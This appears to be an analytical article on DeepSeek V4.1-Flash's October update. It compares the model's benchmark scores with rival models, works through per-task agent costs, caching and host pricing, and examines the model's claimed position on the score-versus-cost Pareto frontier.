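DeepSeek had time to include GPT-6 Astra in the table. Datacurve had a score for it by 22 September, and DeepSeek reportedly included Astra in the chart, so the company knew the score or could have looked it up. Leaving Astra out did not make DeepSeek's DeepSWE result look better, because Astra's score of 74.1 is almost the same as the one the table gives for Opus 5.

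The omission of a stronger American model probably matters more in the other rows. On tests where Opus 5 already beats DeepSeek's model by a wide margin, a stronger model would presumably have increased the gap. DeepSeek could have included one by adding a column to the table.

### The other rows of DeepSeek's table

The table below covers six of the tests and takes the rivals' scores from the September table. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, vLLM's set-up guide, also gives the two DeepSeek scores for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Humanity's Last Exam.

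| Test | What it asks for | September version | October version | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | a new feature in an existing program | 74.2 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | a job done on the command line | 31.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| ProgramBench | a whole program, rebuilt from scratch | 20.3 | 29.1 | 37.0 | 23.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | answers to very hard academic questions | 36.8 | 42.6 | 56.3 | 44.5 |
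| AutomationBench | office routines carried out across business software | 54.8 | 60.5 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam | long pieces of professional work | 31.8 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 26.7 |

All six scores rose, with DeepSWE gaining the least at 2.8 points. The rise across all six is better evidence than the DeepSWE gain alone that the October version improves on the September one, because all six would be unlikely to rise by chance. The 11-point rise on Terminal-Bench 4.0 stands out. OpenAI describes an earlier version of that test as command-line work that requires planning, iteration and tool coordination, which is close to what people want from an agent.

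ProgramBench is relevant to DeepSeek's claim that the new model can build complete projects. The score rose from 20.3 to 29.1, so the model now beats GPT-5.6 Sol but is still eight points behind Opus 5. The row is labelled "Almost@1", which suggests that DeepSeek counts programs that pass almost everything, so the 29.1 probably includes some unfinished ones.

The October model scores higher than Opus 5 on DeepSWE, AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, and lower on the other three benchmarks. Its lead on AutomationBench is ten points, more than three times its lead on DeepSWE. For a company that wants to automate its office routines, the AutomationBench result may be a better reason to choose the model than the result DeepSeek put in its chart.

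The lead on Agents' Last Exam is the most doubtful of the three. DeepSeek's table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 26.7, but the website gmagazine reports a figure of 52.7 from OpenAI's own table for what appears to be the same exam. That gap is too large to be ordinary variation, so the two companies must have used different set-ups or scoring methods, perhaps with credit for partly finished work in only one of them. The October model leads Sol by almost nine points in DeepSeek's table but would trail it by 17 if OpenAI's figure were used. The row is useful only if DeepSeek's numbers for all the models come from the same kind of test. The September card says that DeepSeek used the exam's official harness for its own model, but it doesn't say where the rivals' scores came from.

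The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ProgramBench. DeepSeek tested the September version on both in the Minimal mode of its own harness. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same model scored 6.5 points higher in that mode than in Codex. If the rival models were tested in harnesses that suited them less well, the table understates Opus 5's lead.

Opus 5's large lead on Humanity's Last Exam seems to depend on the models having to answer without tools. DeepSeek's September table gave scores both with and without tools. Tools raised the older version of V4.1-Flash from 36.8 to 63.9 and Opus 5 from 56.3 to 63.6, which eliminated the gap. This is probably because DeepSeek's model has memorised less and gains more from looking things up. DeepSeek's tests of its base models, the versions before training as assistants and agents, also suggest that V4.1-Flash has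 memorised less. It scored 42.3 on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, while the older, much larger V4-Pro scored 55.2. People who ask the model factual questions without a search tool will notice this weakness, though those who use it as an agent with one may never do so.

DeepSWE is atypical of the table. In September, V4.1-Flash and Opus 5 both had scores on 15 tests, and V4.1-Flash led on five of them. The Next Web pointed out some of the clearer gaps at the time. Six of the 15 were coding tests, and V4.1-Flash led on two of these, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, both by less than two points. It trailed by 11 to 21 points on the other four, which were Terminal-Bench 3.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0, ProgramBench and NL2Repo-Bench, where the model writes a whole code repository from a written description. The October update has roughly halved the gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ProgramBench.

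V4.1-Flash has a broader lead over the Chinese rivals. In September, it already beat Kimi K3 on every agent and coding test for which DeepSeek listed both models. GLM-5.3 was then ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 37.9 to 31.2, but the October version of V4.1-Flash has overtaken GLM-5.3 on that test.

A model's DeepSWE score may be a poor predictor of its performance on other coding work. In DeepSeek's table, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are 0.6 points apart on DeepSWE, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3 scored 12.6 and GLM-5.3 scored 37.9.

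## Working out the average cost of a task

DeepSeek's case for V4.1-Flash depends on cost as much as on score. The chart in its October announcement reportedly shows an average cost of about $0.20 per DeepSWE attempt, down from about $0.49 for the September version. Both amounts are read from the chart because the announcement's text has no cost figures. The cost of an attempt depends on how many tokens of each kind the agent uses and what the provider charges for them, which can change independently.

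### The formula

DeepSeek has separate prices for cached input (text it has already processed and stored), new input and output. The cost of one step is

cost = cached input × cache-hit price + new input × full price + output × output price

and the cost of an attempt is the sum over all its steps. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, lists the off-peak prices as $0.003, $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens, in that order. Peak prices are exactly double. Peak hours run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, which is most of the working day in Beijing. They make up 35 of the week's 168 hours. An office in New York never meets them during the day, while one in Berlin pays double until 11 in the morning in winter.

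Cached input matters because the model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the whole record at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The harness resends 2,000 tokens at the second step, 4,000 at the third and 198,000 at the hundredth. Over 100 steps, the agent produces and collects only 200,000 tokens of text, but the harness resends 9.9 million. If each of *n* steps adds *a* tokens, the harness resends *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total, so an attempt with twice as many steps resends about four times as many tokens.

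Real bills show the same pattern. When Vals AI tested Claude Opus 5 in mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark with shorter tasks, the model used 1.09 million tokens and cost $1.29 per task. At Anthropic's full input price of $5 per million, those tokens would have cost at least $5.45, so at least 85% of them must have been cached input.

### A worked example

Take an attempt with 10 million tokens of cached input, 0.4 million of new input and 0.1 million of output. These counts are invented, and would fit an attempt of about 40 long steps. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices the bill is

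10 × $0.003 + 0.4 × $0.15 + 0.1 × $0.60 = $0.03 + $0.06 + $0.06 = $0.15

The average task costs $0.30 at peak hours. Without caching, DeepSeek would charge the full price for all 10.4 million input tokens, and the off-peak cost would be $1.62, almost eleven times what it is with caching.

A price cut on another model makes it possible to check whether 10 million is realistic. *Unofficial Community Analysis*, a web page about DeepSWE results, recalculated the cost of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Pro after Xiaomi lowered its prices. The average fell from $1.99 to $0.13 per attempt, although the attempts themselves had not changed. With C, N and O for the millions of cached, new and output tokens, the two price lists give two equations:

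0.20C + 1.00N + 3.00O = 1.99

0.0036C + 0.435N + 0.87O = 0.13

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, but the possible values are much narrower because no count can be negative. C must be between about 8 and 9 million, N at most about 0.23 million, and O at most about 0.12 million. The invented example is therefore about right for cached input and output but somewhat high for new input, at least for MiMo.

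The table shows what the same invented attempt would cost at the rates Franzen gives for three rivals, excluding any extra charge for storing text in the cache.

| Model | Cached input, per million | New input, per million | Output, per million | Bill for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
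| Kimi K3 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $5.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.40 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $7.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $9.50 |

The Opus 5 bill is 63 times DeepSeek's off-peak bill and 32 times its peak bill. It matters whether a claim that V4.1-Flash costs a sixtieth as much as Opus 5 comes from measured costs or only from price lists. Opus 5's price is 33 times DeepSeek's for new input, 42 times for output and 167 times for cached input, so a comparison of prices can give any multiple from 33 to 167, depending on the mix of tokens. It also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens on a task, and they don't.

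DeepSeek's largest advantage is in cached input. It takes 98% off the input price for a cache hit, compared with 90% for the three rivals. In the example, rereading makes up a fifth of DeepSeek's bill and more than half of the bill for Opus 5. Rereading would reach half of the bill after about 160 steps of the same size with DeepSeek, compared with 37 with Opus 5. Long attempts therefore favour DeepSeek even more than its other prices do.

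### The fall from $0.49 to $0.20

If the chart readings are right, the October version costs 59% less per attempt than the September one. Since the list prices stayed the same, the saving must come from fewer tokens, more cache hits or cheaper billing hours.

The worked example gives an idea of how much each of these could do alone:

| Change | Bill before | Bill after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many steps | $0.15 | $0.07 | 55% |
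| Half as many output tokens | $0.15 | $0.12 | 22% |
| Cached share of input up from 82% to 96% | $0.37 | $0.15 | 59% |
| Off-peak prices instead of peak | $0.30 | $0.15 | 50% |

A better cache hit rate is unlikely to explain the fall, although a modest improvement would account for all of it. mini-swe-agent normally only adds to the end of the record, so nearly everything it resends should match the stored text in both versions. The model's architecture didn't change either.

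A difference in billing hours is harder to rule out. DeepSeek's September release note, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, sets off-peak rates at half of peak rates, and the caption of the October chart doesn't mention either. If DeepSeek priced the September version at peak rates and the October version at off-peak rates, the September figure would fall from $0.49 to $0.245 when both are priced off-peak, and the real saving would be only 18%. That would be a strange way to draw a chart, and there is no sign that DeepSeek did it. The more practical problem is that readers can't tell whether $0.20 is the peak or off-peak cost. If it is the off-peak cost, the same attempt costs $0.40 at peak times, such as a Tuesday morning in Beijing.

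Some sources list DeepSeek's off-peak prices and others list its peak prices. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), on the price-tracking site ModelIndex.ai, lists the off-peak prices. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists the peak prices, along with an average cost of $0.26 per task on its own, different set of tests. A reader comparing the two pages could easily mistake the difference for a doubling of the price.

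That leaves fewer steps and shorter outputs, which is consistent with DeepSeek's claims of faster completion and shorter outputs. Shorter outputs alone probably aren't enough, because even with no output, the bill in the example would fall by only 44%. Unless output makes up a much larger share of V4.1-Flash's real bill, the October version must also finish in fewer steps.

A model that thinks a little longer at each step may end up cheaper if it then makes fewer requests. The mini-swe-agent data set *DeepSeek V4 Flash SWE-bench Verified Trajectories* (2026) illustrates this by comparing an older DeepSeek model with and without written reasoning. With reasoning on, the model wrote 11% more but made 9% fewer requests and used 8% fewer tokens in total. The sample is about ten tasks, too few for the exact percentages to mean much.

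DeepSeek has a direct way to shorten outputs in training. The technical report for the September version, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, describes a penalty that lowers the reward for an attempt in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens, up to a cap. The strength of the penalty depends on the effort setting b:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here b_min is the lowest effort used in training, k₀ is the penalty at that effort, and τ controls how fast the penalty fades as effort rises. Each time effort rises by τ, the penalty falls to about 37% of its previous value, so the model learns to write more at higher effort. A larger k₀ would shorten the reasoning at every setting. DeepSeek hasn't said whether it changed any of this in October.

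Training can change what "effort 100" means, so two versions at that setting may do different amounts of thinking. This matters for the size of the saving because, according to the technical report, the last step up to effort 100 made the September version's attempts 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for only marginal gains. If the chart is right, the October version achieved a higher score at a lower cost.

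Direct measurements could replace most of this guesswork. Epoch AI keeps the average cost, output tokens and number of steps for every entry it takes from Datacurve's leaderboard, so an entry for each version would show where the saving came from. Datacurve runs 113 tasks four times for each entry, which would cost about $90 at $0.20 an attempt.

### What rivals cost on DeepSWE

Price lists don't show how many tokens a model needs, so measured costs are the better comparison. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) shared Datacurve's 20 June leaderboard on Hacker News. Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol against DeepSeek's older flagship, V4-Pro. The last column divides each cost by the $0.20 from DeepSeek's chart.

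| Model and effort | Average cost per attempt | Steps | Source | Multiple of $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | $21.63 | 88 | Datacurve | 108 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $8.37 | 53 | Together AI | 42 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | $7.23 | 82 | Datacurve | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | about $0.49 | – | DeepSeek's chart | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, August version | $0.24 | 146 | Together AI | 1.2 |

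If $0.20 is an off-peak figure, the cost ratios between the American models and V4.1-Flash are half as large at peak hours. GPT-5.5 would still cost 18 times as much as V4.1-Flash, and Fable 5 would cost 54 times as much. No plausible error in reading the chart would account for differences this large.

The exact ratios are much less certain, because cost depends heavily on effort level and Together AI's two results may come from a different level than the rest. In the September technical report, V4.1-Flash used about 2.5 times as many output tokens at effort 100 as at effort 25, and its DeepSWE score rose from 66.0 to 74.2. Running GPT-5.5 below xhigh would presumably also cost less than $7.23.

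The difference between the two models in Datacurve's list comes from token use as well as price. Fable 5 averaged 119,000 output tokens per attempt and GPT-5.5 averaged 46,000, although they took almost the same number of steps. GPT-5.6 Sol's bill is a second check on the worked example, which came to $7.60 at Sol's prices.

V4-Pro's average cost looks oddly low. It was half that of the September Flash, even though V4-Pro took 146 steps and its list prices, before DeepSeek retired it, were more than three times those of V4.1-Flash. Together AI may have used lower prices or a lower effort setting, or V4.1-Flash may have written far more at effort 100. Until somebody runs both models under the same conditions, the $0.24 and $0.20 figures don't establish which of DeepSeek's models is cheaper to use.

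### Why DeepSeek can charge so little

V4.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 384 specialised blocks, called experts, and sends a token through only six of them, plus one that every token uses. The model therefore uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters for each token it writes, and 8 billion for each token it reads. As a result, a token of new input needs roughly half the computation of a token of output.

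Caching removes most of that work. As a model reads, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later text. The provider stores these numbers in a key-value cache. When the agent sends its record back, the provider loads them and processes only the new text.

Storage then becomes the problem, because the cache grows with every token and the provider has to keep one for each active conversation. V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes of GPU memory per token, or about 445 megabytes for the record in the worked example, which ends at about 500,000 tokens. The previous model, V4-Flash, would need about four times as much. DeepSeek's first language model used 437 times as much per token as V4.1-Flash, so it would need about 194 gigabytes.

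DeepSeek made the cache smaller by having groups of layers share one set of stored numbers and by storing most of those numbers with about four bits each. Together, these changes cut the cache's memory use to about a quarter of V4-Flash's.

DeepSeek also shrank the copy of the cache that stays on disk between requests. Every layer keeps detailed information about the last 128 tokens, which took up nearly half the disk space in the previous generation. V4.1-Flash stores this information only briefly and, when it is missing, rebuilds it by rereading the last 128 tokens. The result is approximate, because an exact reconstruction would take 128 tokens for every layer involved, but DeepSeek reports a negligible loss of quality. This roughly halves a cache already reduced to a quarter of its previous size, giving the eighth of the disk space that DeepSeek advertises. The company says it keeps the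 main part of the cache for at least 72 hours, so an agent that resumes a task within that time can usually avoid paying the full input price again.

Long records also slow the model down very little. According to the technical report, the computation per token written grows by only a quarter when the preceding text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. An agent's hundredth step therefore takes hardly more computation per token written than its first.

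### A price is not a serving cost

These savings make a low price possible, but they don't determine it. In August DeepSeek raised its prices without releasing a more expensive design. Fortune's *deepseek increases prices for ai services by multiple times* (2026) reported that V4-Flash output went from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak hours and half that at other times. APIYI (2026), a reseller of access to AI models, also listed the changes for input. At those prices, the worked example would have cost $0.11 in early August and, from 16 August, $0.22 off-peak or $0.45 at peak hours. On V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September, it would have cost $0.15 or $0.30. A cost-per-task chart drawn in late August would therefore have shown V4-Flash costing two to four times as much for the same work as a chart drawn in July.

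Other companies' prices are a partial check on whether DeepSeek is selling at a loss. Because the weights are open, anyone with the hardware can offer the October model, and by 18 October eight other companies were doing so. The table shows what the worked example would cost at their list prices, as collected by ModelIndex.ai.

| Host | Cached input, per million | New input, per million | Output, per million | Bill for the example |
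|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | $0.003 | $0.098 | $0.294 | $0.10 |
| Cloudflare | $0.003 | $0.10 | $0.60 | $0.13 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
| Relace | $0.008 | $0.05 | $0.60 | $0.16 |
| InferenceNet | $0.008 | $0.08 | $0.50 | $0.16 |
| Fireworks, Parasail, Prime Intellect | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| Baseten | $0.007 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.31 |

DeepSeek's price is near the middle of the range. Two hosts charge less than DeepSeek does off-peak, two come within about a cent of its off-peak bill, and four charge roughly its peak price at all hours. This makes it less likely that DeepSeek is selling far below cost to win customers, because the other hosts would have to be doing the same without the publicity that DeepSeek gets from a cheap model.

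Hosts watch each other's prices and may accept losses for a while to attract developers. Some have investors' money to spend, including DeepInfra, the cheapest host, which has announced a $107 million funding round. DeepInfra also cut its prices sharply within a few weeks. For the September version, it charged $0.30 for new input, $1.20 for output and $0.06 for cached input, which would put the example at $0.84. The example now comes to $0.10, mostly because the cached rate is a twentieth of what it was. The cost of running the model can hardly have fallen that fast.

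Relace charges a third of DeepSeek's price for new input, but the example costs slightly more there because Relace's cached input is almost three times as expensive as DeepSeek's. The cached rate is therefore worth checking early when choosing a host for an agent. InferenceNet's context limit is 262,000 tokens, so the attempt in the example, whose record grows to 500,000 tokens, could not finish there.

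Hardware measurements give another rough check. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026), a research paper on this architecture, reports that each token of new input in a single prompt took 60.8 microseconds on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips and 18.8 on a unit of the newer GB200. The H200 server would therefore read about 59 million tokens an hour, worth $8.88 at DeepSeek's off-peak price and twice that at peak. The GB200 unit would bring in about $29 an hour off-peak. A host that pays more than $8.88 an hour for its H200 server would lose money on new input at off-peak rates, unless it processes many prompts together more efficiently than one at a time. Cached input and output also bring in money, so the estimate can't show whether DeepSeek makes a profit. It does suggest that the off-peak price for new input is within the range of real hardware costs, and that the choice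 of chip could decide whether a host makes money.

### What the average leaves out

A buyer's own cost per task can differ from DeepSeek's by far more than the gap between $0.49 and $0.20.

Discounts are the simplest reason actual costs can differ from the chart's. A company whose programmers work Chinese office hours will mostly pay peak rates, whatever rates the chart uses. Some rivals' prices are also temporary. When Franzen compared prices, Google's rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash were set to run only until the end of December 2026.

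The average also covers failed attempts, which aren't cheaper than successful ones. In the small V4-Flash data set, solved tasks took an average of 510,000 tokens and unsolved ones 519,000. Buyers want to know the cost of a solved task, which also depends on the score. Datacurve's scoring leaves out attempts that a provider error cut short, but a customer may still have to pay for the tokens used before the error.

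DeepSWE gives agents no internet access, so its costs include no searches. DeepSeek charges $0.75 per 1,000 searches and the same for fetching pages, though calls made through its tools in DeepSeek Harness, Claude Code and Codex were free until 31 October. A fairly modest amount of research, with 20 searches and 20 page fetches, would add $0.03. If each page is 10,000 tokens long, reading them for the first time adds another $0.03 off-peak. The combined $0.06 is almost a third of the $0.20.

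For most companies, the largest omission is the time people spend checking the result. Suppose a programmer costs $60 an hour, or a dollar a minute. If V4.1-Flash's code takes about eight minutes longer to review or repair than GPT-5.6 Sol's, that cancels the saving from paying $0.20 instead of $8.37. Together AI's comparison of Sol with V4-Pro shows that either model's work could take longer to check. Sol solved 61 tasks in all four attempts and V4-Pro only 35, so a reviewer could rely on Sol more often. But 20% of Sol's failures broke tests that had passed before, against 11% of V4-Pro's, and breaking a working program can cause more trouble than failing to add a feature.

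The cache may also work less well outside the benchmark. A cache hit requires the new request to match the stored text from the first token, so a harness that puts the current time at the top of every prompt gets almost no hits. Some harnesses, including Claude Code, summarise long sessions to save space, but the summary then counts as new input. A service that switches hosts between steps loses the stored text with each switch.

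In the worked example, the bill rises from $0.15 to $0.37 when the cached share of input falls from 96% to 82%. Many buyers might not notice the increase, because the agent's answers would look the same. Franzen reported that in a July VentureBeat survey of 170 companies, only 47% said they rigorously tracked what they spent on AI computing and what they got for it.

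## Reading and redrawing the performance–cost curve

DeepSeek's chart shows score and cost as a single point, 77% at about $0.20. Ranking models by either number alone is easy, but ranking them by both may not produce a single winner, because one model may score higher while another costs less.

### How to find the Pareto frontier

Suppose model A has score s_A and cost per task c_A, and model B has s_B and c_B. A dominates B if

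s_A ≥ s_B and c_A ≤ c_B

and at least one of the two is strictly better. Someone who cares only about score and cost never has a reason to buy B. The Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, consists of the models that no other model in the comparison dominates.

The Pareto frontier consists of the models that beat the best score so far when the list is sorted from cheapest to most expensive. If two models cost the same, the one with the higher score goes first. One pass through the list is enough because any model that dominates another costs the same or less, so it comes earlier.

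Here is the procedure for six models from Datacurve's leaderboard of 20 June, which theanonymousone shared. Datacurve ran all of them in mini-swe-agent.

| Model and effort | Cost per attempt | Score | Best score so far | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | $2.82 | 31% | – | yes |
| GLM-5.2, max | $3.92 | 44% | 31% | yes |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | $5.65 | 52% | 44% | yes |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | $7.23 | 67% | 52% | yes |
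| Claude Opus 4.8, max | $13.22 | 59% | 67% | no |
| Claude Fable 5, max | $21.63 | 70% | 67% | yes |

Opus 4.8 drops off the frontier because GPT-5.5 scores eight points higher at just over half the cost. The leaderboard had three more models, none of them on the frontier. GLM-5.2 dominates Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($5.52, 30%), and GPT-5.5 dominates Gemini 3.5 Flash ($7.34, 37%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro ($9.48, 12%).

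Kimi K2.7 Code scores only 31% but is on the frontier because no other model is as cheap. Apart from ties, the cheapest model in a comparison and the highest-scoring one are always on the frontier.

It is also hard to see on the frontier how much the price of an extra solved task varies. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 adds 15 points for another $1.58 per attempt, or about $10.50 for each extra solved task. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5 adds three points for another $14.40 per attempt, or $480 for each extra solved task.

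### What DeepSeek's chart contains

DeepSeek's chart shows average cost per task on a logarithmic horizontal axis and pass@1 on the vertical axis, according to *DeepSeek新模型登场，用户要给AI付的钱又少了* (Dale, 2026), an article on the Chinese portal ifeng. Each model has several points, one for each reasoning effort. Dale puts the October version's best result, 77.0%, at about 1.3 yuan, a little under $0.20. The September version peaks at about 74%.

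On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. The drop from $0.49 to $0.20 is a difference of 29 cents, while the gap between GPT-6 Astra at $6.52 and Fable 5 at $21.63 is more than $15, yet the first is about three quarters as wide as the second on the chart. The scale suits costs that differ a hundredfold, but readers need the axis labels to judge how much money a gap represents.

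The rivals reportedly include GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek's caption names the harness only for its own model, and the text doesn't identify who tested the others. Datacurve is the most likely source of their results because, according to Epoch AI, its leaderboard data include a mean cost for every effort level.

Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon have higher scores but are apparently missing. LLM Reference lists their scores but not their costs. The next table adds them, along with two cheap models that Together AI tested: DeepSeek's older V4-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The V4-Flash score of about 53% follows from Together AI's figures of 532 solved tasks per $100 and about $0.10 per attempt.

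The cost of GPT-6 Astra comes from results that Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, published on 14 September. Forum user 18924485322 (2026) quotes this figure in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash任务成本远低于GPT-6 Astra，为什么团队收益还要另算？*.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | about $0.10 | about 53% | yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | about $0.20 | 77.0% | yes |
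| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | about $0.49 | 74.2% | no |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.61 | 67.2% | no |
| GPT-6 Astra | $6.52 | 74.1% | no |
| Claude Fable 5 | $21.63 | 70% | no |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not known | 77.9% | only if cheaper than both Muse models |
| Muse Wonder | not known | 78.8% | only if cheaper than Muse Wonder Full |
| Muse Wonder Full | not known | 79.0% | yes |

The October model also dominates all nine models on the June leaderboard, the cheapest of which cost $2.82. It doesn't dominate any of the three models that score higher, because a cheap model at 77% can't give a buyer the extra two points of a more expensive one at 79%. Muse Wonder Full has the highest score, so it is on the frontier at any price.

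The three models also don't displace DeepSeek's model from the curve unless one of them costs $0.20 or less per task. A cost that low would be surprising for a flagship model, but a published figure would confirm it or rule it out.

V4-Flash may not belong on the frontier. The October model can also run at lower effort, and if one of those settings solves more than 53% of tasks for $0.10 or less, V4-Flash should be removed. The September version still scored 66.0% at effort 25, which suggests that the October model would probably exceed 53% at low effort, but whether it would do so for $0.10 or less is uncertain.

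GPT-6 Astra is off the frontier because it scored 2.9 points lower than DeepSeek's model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If Astra's true score were one point higher than DeepSeek's, it would be back on the frontier, at 33 times the cost. It is clear, though, that DeepSeek's model gets about the same score for far less money, even at peak prices.

### Improvement, frontier and best choice

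The English announcement, the Chinese one and the press coverage make three different claims about the October model. They need different evidence.

I think DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 is probably a Pareto improvement on the September version. Checking this requires comparing only those two models, and the new one qualifies if it costs less without scoring lower. At maximum effort, the score rose from 74.2% to 77.0% and the cost per task fell from about $0.49 to $0.20. Some saving would remain even if DeepSeek priced the old version at peak rates and the new one at off-peak rates.

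It could also mean, more strictly, that the new version is at least as good at every level of spending. On the chart, the new line would lie above or to the left of the old one along its whole length. The September version scored 66.0% at effort 25, where it wrote about 40% as many output tokens as at effort 100. If its cost fell in proportion to its output tokens, that setting cost about $0.20, and the October version scores 11 points more for the same money.

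Large savings from one version to the next are not unusual. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that its new model at medium effort beats the previous one on the benchmark FrontierCode at 81% lower cost, with 58% fewer steps. However, Cognition built the new model on Kimi K3, so it had more sources of improvement than an update of the same model would.

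The Chinese announcement claims a new Pareto optimum, meaning a place on the frontier, so checking it requires a comparison with every rival. The claim holds among the models in the table with known costs. But a model can be on the frontier and still fail so often that few people would want to use it. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a Princeton University project that compares agents on score and cost. Its page for an older DeepSeek model, *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, lists the model on the frontier of the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard, where it solved 20% of the tasks for $12.55 in total.

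A frontier claim may also leave out a newly released model. On 10 September, Cognition announced that SWE-2 had pushed the frontier forward, scoring 73.0% on DeepSWE at about a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's cost, or about $1.60 per attempt based on Fireworks' figure for Astra. Franzen reported that DeepSeek had launched V4.1-Flash the night before, California time. V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 74.2%, and cost less, at about $0.49, so SWE-2 was probably not on the DeepSWE frontier when Cognition announced it.

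The headline of 财新网's *DeepSeek发布新模型 称成为新的最优性价比模型* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Caixin, attributes a third claim to DeepSeek, that the model is the new best value for money. Whether it is the best choice depends on the buyer. If a solved task is worth V dollars, the average gain from an attempt is

pV − c

where p is the pass rate and c is the cost. The table compares three options at different values of V. The third is hypothetical, with the score of Muse Wonder Full and the cost of GPT-6 Astra.

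| Value of a solved task | V4-Flash (53%, $0.10) | V4.1-Flash-1017 (77%, $0.20) | Hypothetical model (79%, $6.52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.06 | $0.03 | −$6.28 |
| $10 | $5.20 | $7.50 | $1.38 |
| $500 | $264.90 | $384.80 | $388.48 |

All three models are on the frontier, and each is the best choice for some users. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 is the best choice when a solved task is worth between about $0.42 and $316. That range covers a lot of ordinary programming work, which is a better reason to choose the model than its place on the frontier.

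The upper limit is very uncertain because it depends on a two-point difference in score. If the more expensive model were really six points better, the limit would be $105. If the two were equally good, the cheaper one would always be the better choice. Failures matter too, because a bad patch can waste time or break something. If each failure costs F dollars, V + F replaces V in the comparison, so a $60 failure lowers the limit from $316 to $256.

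Cognition uses nearly the same formula to train SWE-2. The reward for an attempt is

R = S − λ_e × C

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost, and λ_e is the penalty on cost at effort level e. Dividing the buyer's formula by V shows that λ_e plays the role of 1/V. A large penalty trains the model for a buyer who puts a low value on each task, and a small one for a buyer who will pay for a few more points. Cognition matches each penalty to the slope of the original model's frontier at that effort level, so that training moves the whole curve without changing its shape.

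### The cost of a solved task

Dividing the cost per task by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task. For the October model, this is $0.20 / 0.77, or about $0.26. By coincidence, Artificial Analysis also reports $0.26 for the model on its own tests, but that figure is the average cost of all tasks, including unsolved ones.

The average cost per solved task is $0.26, since a hundred attempts cost $20 and solve 77 tasks on average, leaving 23 unsolved. This is also the expected cost of retrying any given task until it is solved, which takes 1/0.77 = 1.3 attempts on average, but only if the buyer can recognise failures at no extra cost and repeated attempts are independent. Independence means that a task the model has just failed still has a 77% chance of being solved on the next try.

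Together AI's results make it possible to test independence, because they include the share of tasks solved within two and four attempts:

| Model | One attempt | Two, if independent | Two, measured | Four, if independent | Four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | about 53% | 78% | 70.1% | 95% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.2% | 89% | 81.6% | 99% | 90.3% |

Both models do much worse over repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. Some tasks are too hard for them, and a model that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

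The effect on cost can be large. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of success per attempt on 80% of tasks, and a 5% chance on the remaining 20%. Its pass rate is still 77%, but the easy tasks take an average of 1.05 attempts and the hard ones 20, so the average cost of solving a task is $0.97, nearly four times the $0.26. If the model can't solve some tasks at all, the retries never end, so a sensible buyer stops after a few attempts and gives those tasks to a better model or a person.

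Retrying is still useful. Two V4-Flash attempts cost about $0.20 and solve 70.1% of the tasks, more than one Luna attempt solves for $0.61. Together AI notes that this comparison holds only if a verifier can pick out the successful attempt. DeepSWE has hidden tests that can do this, but a company asking for a new feature usually has no such tests, so somebody has to check the code.

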